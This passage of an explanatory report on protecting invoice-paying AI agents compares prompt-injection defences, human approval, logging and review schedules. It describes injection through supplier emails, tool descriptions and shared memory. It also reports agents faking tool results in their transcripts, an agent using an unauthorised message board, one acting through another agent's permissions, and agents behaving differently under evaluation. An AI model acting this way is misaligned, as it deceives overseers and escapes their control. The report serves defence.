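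The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The receiving agent's planner receives only the instruction, and the software rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool result. For example, the orchestrating agent could tell the paying agent to pay the attached invoice, but the paying agent's planner would never read the supplier's text. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

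Those results are a little less impressive than they look. The attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so they were too weak to test the best models. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any data policies. They showed that attackers could not add steps to the plan, but not whether CaMeL protects against false account numbers.

### What the protections cost in completed work

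The table shows results from Chen and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, and from Li and colleagues, who used GPT-4o on AgentDyn. The completion figures come from runs without an attack.

| Test | Protection | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| | Tool Filter and markers around outside text | 0.4% | 77.5% |
| | Model that checks actions, and cleaning of tool results | 0% | 50.0% |
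| | Four defences together | 0% | 5.0% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| | Tool Filter | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| | Progent (tool permissions that change during the task) | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| | DRIFT (a plan that a second check can revise) | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn because it fixes the program at the start, and every AgentDyn task needs a step that nobody could have planned from the request alone. On AgentDojo, Chen and colleagues counted every call in the attacked runs that could change something, whether or not the user wanted it. CaMeL made none, so it apparently blocked the users' own payments along with the attackers'.

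The design did better in other tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the planner full descriptions of what each tool returns, which it needs to write a working program. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent then reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion for those two by less than one further point. For agents that operate a screen, Foerster and colleagues retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

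Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing defences are far from ready for real use. That seems too pessimistic for a routine process such as handling invoices, where most cases take the same few steps. Every task in AgentDyn, by contrast, puts a fixed plan at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues also told their agents never to ask for confirmation, so nobody could approve a step missing from the plan. Their conclusion is more convincing for an open-ended assistant, whose users may ask for anything.

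AgentDojo has a flaw that affects completion under attack. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the injected text overwrites the payment details in the file. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that no agent could then complete the task, however good its protection.

Adding protections can make results worse. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures of their four-defence arrangement to defences interfering with each other. In one case, a defence added marker characters to outside text, which turned the file number 3 into a longer string, and the agent then asked for a file that did not exist. The same could happen to an invoice number. The four defences were also no more secure than the much lighter pair with Tool Filter against attacks written for each arrangement, as both let through 8%.

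Checks also take time. An AgentDojo task took an average of 15 seconds without protection, 23 seconds with the Tool Filter pair, and more than 15 minutes with the action checker and cleaner. A company could accept the longer delay for an overnight payment run, but not for an assistant that answers customers. Comparing an account number with a record takes almost no time because it doesn't need a model.

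### Do people catch what the software misses?

The check could send the £4,200 request to the clerk for approval instead of refusing it. A person would then review the payments that need it, as in stage A, but only if the clerk reads the request before approving it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people often miss dangerous commands when asked to approve them. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones, and only 13.6% of the testers caught it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, which automatically reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

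Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing prompts with its own classifier. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so a clerk paying out the company's money might be more careful. But the drop over a session fits other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do.

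The automated check does not fully replace human review. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous requests, where the user's aim was clear but the exact targets or the risk were not. besthub.dev's summary of the results, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports that 115 of 142 risky actions (81%) went through. The check also blocked about 20% of safe actions. Some of the risky actions it missed were file edits that it did not monitor. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

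One response is to ask users for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and argues that someone who gets five requests will read them more carefully than someone who gets three hundred. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected many of those plans over quality rather than safety, but the rejections show that people do read some requests.

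Better information also helps people judge an agent's requests. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
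| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, but the improvement over a short description is large. Even people using the best screen approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. A clerk who sees one unsafe request a year would probably miss a larger share.

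Letting users write their own rules in advance does not necessarily prevent overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Those who set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data had a rate of blocked overreach 20 percentage points lower than those who approved each action separately. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. People had approved 133 of the 148 actions that went beyond the assigned task and still ran.

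The company should therefore let its rules decide routine cases and have the clerk review only costly or irreversible ones, such as a changed account. The request to the clerk should state that the account differs from the one on record and that the new number came from today's email. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts also show whether an action can be undone. The clerk then needs to check the account number against a source that the thief does not control. Calling the supplier's old phone number would expose a false account number, whereas rereading the email would only confirm it.

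### Identities, logs and rollback

If the agent pays under the clerk's login, nobody can later tell which of them made a payment, and the company can't shut out the agent without also shutting out the clerk. Giving the agent a separate identity fixes both problems. Clinton considers two arrangements clear: an agent has its own account for a single job, or it works for an employee who is at the keyboard and accountable for the result. Accountability becomes unclear when an agent uses an employee's authority in systems the employee isn't watching. At stage C, each request should therefore identify the clerk who started the job, the agent that sent the request and the job itself.

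The log should record each call's arguments and result, the rule that allowed it, and the source of important values such as the account number. Jin and colleagues recommend structured records that let people replay a run step by step. A log would show which other payments used the same account as the £4,200 payment, though it would not have stopped that payment. The agent must not be able to alter the log. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents put false tool results into their own transcripts, so a company needs a record written by the software that carries out the calls.

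One of Clinton's examples shows how permissions and logs work together. Anthropic uses an agent to help with security incidents, and it can read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025, Anthropic changed the agent's model from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 but kept the same tools, permissions and prompts. During an incident, the agent found the cause and, before any human had joined, asked another agent over Slack to write a fix. Staff later learned its reasoning from the logs, and a person reviewed the fix before it went live. Staff could not have predicted this from the agent's own permissions, because it used those of another agent it could reach.

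Rollback limits the damage once somebody notices a mistake. A company can restore an altered supplier record if it keeps earlier versions, but a bank may not be able to recover a transfer. The company can hold every payment to a changed account for a day so that the clerk has time to cancel it, though genuine suppliers who change banks would then wait a day longer for their money. Cleaning up is harder when agents share memory, as Jing and colleagues point out, because a false note may already have influenced other agents.

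Someone also needs a way to stop the agent quickly. In Claude Cowork, an administrator can disable all connectors for every user at once, including in sessions already running, or remove only one connector's write actions.

### What filters and refusal training still contribute

Protections on the text reduce the number of bad requests that reach the authorisation check. Anthropic commissioned an independent test of 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None succeeded against its three newest models with the automated check switched on. Without the check, the average success rate was 0.09%, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. The attackers had prepared their texts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and would probably have done better if they had adapted them to the new ones.

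The text layer matters most when an agent has one very general tool. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that acted only through shell commands, typed instructions that can read files, install software or contact a server. Checking whether an agent has permission to run a command reveals very little about what the command will do. Stronger safety instructions in the prompt reduced attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, though they made some models less useful. Filters designed for chat helped much less, and attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time on a set of especially vulnerable cases.

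Checking the action adds substantial protection when agents have separate tools. In Chen and colleagues' tests, pairs of defences that only changed or filtered text let through an average of 7.1% of attacks, compared with 1.7% for pairs that combined a text defence with a tool restriction or an action check.

Filters and refusals also cover harms that payment rules don't. An authorisation check isn't designed to stop an abusive email to a supplier or a reply that contains an employee's medical details. If a clerk with full authority asks the agent to invent paperwork for a friend's company, the request may pass every permission check, and the model's refusal may be the only protection left.

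## How should a periodic review of coverage respond?

The company in the supplier example could install every control it needs and still lose coverage within a few months. If somebody connects a new tool, the vendor replaces the model, or the clerk who knew the suppliers leaves, the rule that stopped the £4,200 payment may no longer be enough. A periodic review tries to find such gaps before a thief exploits them or an honest mistake gets through.

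### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. These five countries share intelligence in an alliance known as the Five Eyes. Their guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its job requires, or somebody steals or imitates its identity.
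- **Design and configuration:** the organisation sets the system up badly, for example by checking permissions only when the agent starts.
- **Behaviour:** the agent takes a harmful shortcut, misreads its goal or follows an attacker's instructions.
- **Structure:** a fault in one agent or tool spreads to others.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out afterwards which agent or decision caused the harm.

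One of the agencies' invented scenarios resembles the supplier example. An organisation has an agent manage procurement approvals and write to vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually start relying on this agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

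A careful check at deployment could have found the excessive access, but not the other agents' reliance on this one, which developed later without anybody deciding on it. Only a later review of the whole arrangement would have shown that a fault in one agent could now affect several.

The agencies recommend starting agents with little access and autonomy and adding more in phases. Continuous evaluation should inform each decision to extend an agent's access or to reduce it after a failure. The agencies also recommend logging every change to agents' identities and privileges, and regularly auditing those logs for drift, impersonation and misconfiguration. Organisations should keep a registry of approved agents, periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any that are not listed.

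They also advise using agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, the company should not have moved to stage B, because the agent there can send money. It could still let the agent prepare payments for a clerk to submit. Many organisations seem to have decided otherwise, since many public MCP servers can already make payments. But the advice means that a review should be free to conclude that an agent must lose a tool, not just that it needs another filter.

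### What standards and the law say about repeated review

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide for any organisation that develops or uses AI. Its main text, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), recommends that organisations plan periodic reviews, decide how often to hold them and assign responsibility for them. It also recommends an inventory of AI systems, regular assessment of whether existing controls work, monitoring in production, and a process for managing changes. The assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system.

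The framework sets no review interval. NIST's *Govern*, part of the accompanying playbook, allows monitoring in real time or at a specific frequency, and suggests that organisations ask what interval suits the system's purpose. This flexibility is reasonable in a document that covers systems as different as spam filters and hospital software, but it means a finance department has to choose its own interval.

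NIST is revising its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), which was written before most businesses had agents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it. Those removals would not affect the framework's guidance on reviews.

The European Union's AI Act makes repeated review a legal duty for high-risk systems. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, describes risk management as a continuous process that needs "regular systematic review and updating" throughout a system's life. The duty does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according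 to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

Article 9 would probably not cover the invoice agent even then. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* lists the standalone high-risk areas, which include employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not paying suppliers. If the company later used the same agent to screen job applicants, it would have to check again, because a new use can change its legal position even when the model, tools and permissions stay the same.

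*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider's first task under the Act is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. It also argues that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This is legal analysis, not a court ruling, but the practical need for an inventory applies to low-risk agents too, because a reviewer cannot tell what has changed without an earlier record.

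The same paper discusses the boundary between an agent's expected adaptation and a "substantial modification", the Act's term for certain unplanned changes that affect whether a system complies. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, reproduces the Commission's list of guidelines for the Act. The list includes a guideline on substantial modification and a voluntary template for monitoring high-risk systems after their release.

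### Separate lists for models and agents

OWASP, an open community best known for ranking security flaws in web applications, has published a list of the ten main risks for LLM applications since 2023. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) added a separate list for applications with agents and kept the older one in use. A contributor said the lists were separate because LLM security had "focused on single model interactions", whereas agents can plan, persist and delegate.

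The table gives both lists in order. The LLM ranking comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the agentic list comes from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Entries in the same row do not correspond to each other.

| | LLM applications, 2026 | Agentic applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
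| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing) | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
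| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in searchable document stores) | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

The LLM list is probably enough for stage A. The invoice agent at stage B needs both lists, and insecure communication and cascading failures first become relevant at stage C.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate most of the agentic risks with real incidents, and the examples show how much the categories overlap. They use Amazon's coding assistant as an example of tool misuse, although the attacker got into the official release through an over-broad access token, which would also fit two other entries. They list Replit's deleted database under rogue agents, although narrower permissions would also have prevented the deletion. The list is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about each workflow than for classifying incidents.

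The 2026 LLM list narrows the division a little. OWASP (2026) says the edition draws on thousands of real incidents and links its entries to the agentic list. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, calls it the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large set of incident data. He thinks expert opinion and the data match most clearly on excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, concludes that security should assume AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what it can do.

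NIST divides the subject more finely. It is developing control overlays, which, as NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains, are complete sets of security controls that NIST tailors from a general baseline. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays:

- assistants and other uses of generative AI
- predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify
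- single agents
- multi-agent systems
- AI developers.

Stages A, B and C would thus each have their own overlay. So far, the only draft on the project's page is an annotated outline of the predictive overlay, from January 2026. The company still cannot use any of the three overlays that would fit its work, more than a year after NIST published the concept paper in August 2025.

NIST also renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not alter documents that NIST had already issued, so searching for later drafts under only one name may miss something.

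NIST has moved faster on describing attacks. In November, it released a draft taxonomy of attacks and mitigations with a new, separate index for agents (NIST, 2026). The draft is open for comment until 18 December. Reviewers can already use it to name the attacks they want to test, but it does not replace a specified set of controls.

### What a review should cover

The published guidance, read together, asks a review to answer these questions:

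1. Which agents, tools, connectors and permissions does the organisation have?
2. What has changed since the last review?
3. Which protection acts at each point where harm could occur?
4. Does that protection run every time, can it stop the action, and when did somebody last test it?
5. Who is responsible for each gap?

The inventory comes first because everything else depends on it. NIST's playbook suggests recording contacts, incident response plans and links to the software, so that people can quickly find out, for example, when a model last changed. It also warns that a partial inventory may be less valuable than a full one. For agents, the inventory has to include permissions and anything that several agents can both read and write, because a list of model names would be of little use at stage C.

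An inventory that relies on people reporting their own agents will probably be incomplete. Keren Katz, who helped lead OWASP's agentic list, says companies are already exposed to attacks on agents, often "without realizing that agents are running in their environments". The Five Eyes agencies recommend comparing registered agents with running ones, which would find some of the unreported agents, especially if the company also checked its live logins and access tokens.

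A gap needs a named owner because everyone who could deal with it may expect someone else to. At the invoice company, the finance department, the security team and the connector's supplier could all reasonably think that somebody else checks tool descriptions. The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. NIST allows the owner to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. An owner may therefore leave a gap open, but should record that decision in writing and set a date to reconsider it.

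How companies should divide responsibility is less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work. In the meantime, a company that buys an agent should define each party's responsibilities in its contracts.

### A detector that nobody has connected

Reviewers can easily skip the fourth question, whether a protection can actually stop anything, when a product's feature list looks complete. Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) openly reports gaps between detection and enforcement in the company's own toolkit for governing agents. In April 2026, Microsoft compared version 1.1.0 of the toolkit with the ten risks in OWASP's 2023 list. The toolkit could detect nine of them, but for six of the ten, the detectors were only separate utilities that its usual enforcement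 process did not use. Microsoft rated none of the ten as fully mitigated.

Some of the examples would matter directly to the invoice company:

- The injection detector recognised known English phrases, but no integration ran it automatically before an agent acted. It also did not scan the results of tool calls, where a supplier's email would arrive.
- A scanner could find altered tool descriptions, but the gateway that allowed or refused calls ignored its findings.
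- A tracker warned when an agent exceeded its token budget and then let the agent continue.
- The emergency off switch worked only if a person typed a command.
- The log stored the full parameters of every call, including any passwords or personal data, so the log itself could leak them.

Other parts of the toolkit could block actions by refusing tools that were not on an approved list, limiting the number of calls in a session, and holding calls until a person approved them. In one integration, for Microsoft's own agent framework, a detector of rogue behaviour could also stop the agent automatically. So two companies with the same version could have had different protection, depending on how they had connected it.

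Microsoft calls this an internal self-assessment, not an audit. The company checked the code in two independent scans and then tried to bypass each protection, which makes the findings more credible than an ordinary list of features. Later versions may have closed some of the gaps, so the results are a poor guide to the toolkit today. The assessment is still useful as a model for what to ask any vendor: which detectors run by default, which text they check, and what happens when one raises an alarm.

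### Coverage in the supplier example

Suppose the company reviews all three stages of the invoice process. A content filter reads the opening message and the final reply. At stages B and C, code compares the account number in each payment request with the supplier's record, but an agent may still edit that record. Each payment has a £5,000 limit. The four agents at stage C have separate logins and share one store of notes. The company's coverage table might look like this.

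| Possible harm | A: model summarises, clerk acts | B: one agent reads, looks up and pays | C: orchestrating agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse or personal data in text | Covered by the filter and the clerk | Partly; the filter does not read emails sent through a tool | Partly; the filter also misses messages between agents |
| Payment to a thief's account | Covered if the clerk phones the supplier | Gap; the agent can edit the record and then pay | Gap; one agent can edit the record and another pay |
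| Duplicate payment after a timeout | Covered; the clerk can look for the earlier payment | Gap; the accounting system accepts a repeated request | Gap; two agents may also send the same request |
| Altered tool description | Does not arise; the model has no tools | Gap; nothing blocks a changed description | Gap; every agent with tools has this problem |
| False note in memory | Does not arise; the model has no memory | Gap; notes do not show their source | Gap; all four agents use the same notes |
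| Access that outlasts its purpose | Covered; the clerk's login closes when the clerk leaves | Gap; the agent's login has no end date | Gap; four logins have no end date |
| A payment that nobody can trace | Covered; it carries the clerk's login | Partly; the log shows the run but not where the account number came from | Gap; four logs have no shared job number |

The filter works as well at stage C as it did at stage A. Coverage fell because the clerk had been doing jobs nobody had listed as protections, such as remembering earlier payments and phoning suppliers. A review that only tested whether the old protections still worked would find nothing wrong.

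Some gaps matter much more than others, so a review should not use the number of gaps as a score. NIST's playbook describes a common way to rank risks by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its impact. Suppose timeouts cause ten duplicate payments of £400 a month, and the company recovers 95% of the money. The expected loss is £200 a month. A thief who takes £5,000 once every two years costs about £208 a month. If the company ignored the recovered money, the duplicates would look far worse than the theft. The frequency of theft is also little better than a guess, so the company should not read much into small differences.

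A second table, for the protections at stage B, would record whether each one works in practice.

| Protection | Can it stop a payment? | Latest test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account must match the supplier's record | Yes, every time | Stopped a wrong account, but not after the agent had edited the record | Finance systems manager |
| £5,000 limit | Yes, every time | Refused £9,000, but allowed two payments of £4,500 | Finance director |
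| Injection filter | Only by blocking the opening message | None with a supplier's email | Security team |
| Scan for altered tool descriptions | No; it sends a weekly report | None | Nobody |
| Off switch | Yes, if a person uses it | None outside office hours | Nobody |

A feature list would show all five protections as present. But only the account check and the limit act on every payment, and both failed when the test used more than one call. The simplest way to fix the account check is to remove the agent's permission to edit bank details. The company can also apply the £5,000 limit to the total for each invoice and make the scanner block any tool whose description has changed. Somebody should then repeat the tests, including some ordinary payments, in case a fix has blocked legitimate work. The scanner and the off switch also need owners, or their problems will probably still be there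 at the next review.

### Calendar, triggers or continuous monitoring?

Calendar reviews are easy to plan, and they can catch changes that nobody reported. Their main weakness is delay. Suppose gaps appear at random times, a review takes place every T days, and each review finds a given gap with probability d. The average time before somebody finds a gap is

T/2 + T(1 − d)/d = T(1/d − 1/2).

If reviews happen every T days, a gap in coverage exists for an average of T/2 days before the next review. If each review has a probability d of finding the gap, missed detections add an average of T(1 − d)/d days. For quarterly reviews that find every gap (T = 91 and d = 1), the average total is about 45 days, in which an agent that completes 10,000 runs a month would complete about 15,000. If each review finds only half the gaps, the average rises to about 137 days.

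More frequent reviews help only if they remain thorough. If a review every 30 days finds a quarter of the gaps each time, a gap goes unnoticed for 105 days on average, more than twice as long as with thorough quarterly reviews. A company with limited staff may do better with four thorough reviews a year than with twelve hurried ones.

If a change triggers the review, the review can happen before the change goes live, which removes the delay. New tools, models, permissions and agents are the obvious triggers. For example, after a change of model alone, Anthropic's incident-response agent asked another agent to write a fix. Changes to the system prompt should also trigger a review, because its wording can strongly affect how often a model makes forbidden calls.

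Incidents should also trigger a review, even when they caused no harm. The Five Eyes agencies advise prioritising cases in which a guardrail acted or a person refused an action. OpenAI had such a warning when staff noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A trigger achieves little unless somebody has the authority to pause the work until the review is finished.

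Triggers also fail when nobody notices the change. A connector's supplier can alter a tool description without telling the company, and in the procurement scenario the other agents' reliance grew with no single event to report. If triggers catch a share q of the gaps before they open, and calendar reviews find the rest, the average delay becomes

(1 − q) × T(1/d − 1/2).

If q is 70% and each quarterly review finds half the remaining gaps, this is about 41 days instead of 137. Software can raise q by checking tool descriptions, permissions and running agents against the approved list every day.

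Continuous monitoring lets a company respond within minutes, and it covers what agents do as well as how the company has configured them. The agencies recommend monitoring tool calls, memory, privilege changes and decisions as well as inputs and outputs. They also warn that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive. False alarms add to the work, as the ATBench results showed. Monitoring also does not reveal that an off switch has no owner, or that nobody thought to include a type of harm in the coverage table.

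Some harm also falls on people the company's monitoring does not cover, as with the false murder tip that Anthropic reported to the police 81 days later. A contact address for outsiders who notice problems would help, and NIST's framework calls for a way for affected people to report them.

For the invoice process, it would be sensible to monitor payments continuously, check for configuration changes daily with software, and update the coverage table before any change that affects what the agent can do. A full review could follow every quarter and after each incident. Adding a read-only lookup might require only an hour's check of the affected rows, while adding a tool that can move money should lead to a review of the whole table. The quarterly interval is a judgement, and a company that changes its agents every week may need a shorter one.

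### Is there evidence that reviews reduce harm?

No published study seems to compare losses at organisations that review their agents' coverage with losses at similar organisations that do not. The Five Eyes guidance gives no data on outcomes, and NIST's framework describes good practice without measuring its effect. OWASP's incident data can help a company decide which risks to examine first, but it does not show whether reviewing those risks prevents losses.

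The evidence for individual controls is better. In Chen and colleagues' tests, for example, pairs of defences that included a tool restriction or an action check let through far fewer attacks than pairs that worked only on text. A review should therefore reduce a company's risk if it leads the company to add such a control. A report without changes gives no such benefit, and may do harm if managers take the completed table as proof of safety.

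OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have given early warning of the Hugging Face break-in, but this is the developer's own judgement about an attack it had already studied. There is no comparable evidence for quarterly reviews or reviews triggered by a change. The case for them is that a company cannot repair a gap it has not found, and that they have long been used in ordinary computer security.

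Even a careful review can reach wrong conclusions about what it tests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that evaluations of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that this can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently while being evaluated. These problems mostly affect tests of the model's judgement. Testing whether the accounting system rejects a wrong account number is much more dependable because ordinary code gives the same answer each time. This is another reason to put the important rules in code.

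A company can at least measure how well its own reviews work. It could plant harmless faults in a test copy of the system, such as a login that should have expired or a tool description that differs from the approved one, and count how many the reviewers find. If they find six out of ten, the best estimate of d, the detection rate, is 60%, though with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Recording when each real change happened and when somebody noticed it would give the actual delay.

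Such records would not show whether the company loses less money than one that reviews its agents once a year. Finding that out would require comparable incident data from many organisations, and NIST's November report still lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for further work.
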